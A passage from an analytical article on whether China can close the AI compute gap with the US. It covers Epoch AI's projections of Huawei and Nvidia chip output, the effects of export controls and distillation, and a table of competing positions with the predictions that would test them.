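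McGuire thinks the comparison with cars is misleading. Foreign carmakers neglected electric vehicles, but Nvidia and TSMC are investing heavily in the technology China is trying to master, and they have access to machines China can't buy. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, but Chan says commercial use is probably years away. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030.

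Suppose Huawei produces 15 million H100e in 2030, the middle of Epoch AI's optimistic range, and then increases its annual output 2.5-fold each year. If Nvidia's annual output stayed at its expected 2028 level of about 100 million, Huawei would match it in about 2032. If Nvidia's output instead grew by 50% a year after 2028, Huawei would catch up in about 2035. These growth rates are hypothetical, and 2.5-fold annual growth would be very hard to sustain for five years.

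Slower growth in frontier compute would also help China. OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their compute faster than the global total has grown, and Epoch AI notes that they can't do so indefinitely. Once they use most of the available supply, continued fourfold growth would require the industry to more than double its spending every year. If growth slows, the compute needed to compete will rise more slowly, and China's large electricity supply will become more useful as its chip output grows.

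Epoch AI thinks the compute gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years and is more uncertain about the longer run. China could therefore plausibly overtake in the 2030s, but only if several things go right for it. If AI greatly speeds up its own development before then, parity in chips may come too late to close the gap in models.

### What each position predicts

| Position | Distinctive prediction | Evidence that would count against it |
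|---|---|---|
| Total compute decides | Even if Chinese models score as well as American ones, fewer Chinese developers stay near the frontier and they serve far fewer users | Several Chinese developers keep pace and serve the world without much more compute |
| Sufficient compute is enough | The lag stays at a few months while the compute ratio grows | The lag grows in step with the compute ratio |
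| Adoption matters more | Chinese industry gains more from AI even as its best models fall further behind | Gains go mainly to countries with the best models and the most compute |
| Controls speed self-sufficiency | Chinese chip production rises faster under controls than it would with open sales | Tool shortages hold production down despite guaranteed demand |

The last prediction is the hardest to check, because nobody can observe how Chinese chipmaking would have developed without controls. The first two should be easier to tell apart in 2027, which the consultant Paul Triolo calls "a critical year" for Chinese training systems, according to Lin. As a benchmark, Chan proposes the performance of Chinese models trained entirely on domestic chips.

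Chinese laboratories are losing rented chips and distilled data at the same time, so either loss could cause a longer lag. The timing may help to distinguish them. Chan expects the loss of distilled data to slow the smaller updates between major releases first, because it affects post-training, while a shortage of compute should hurt the large pretraining runs behind new flagships most. If the updates keep arriving on schedule but Kimi K4 and its rivals are late or disappointing, a shortage of chips will be the more likely explanation.
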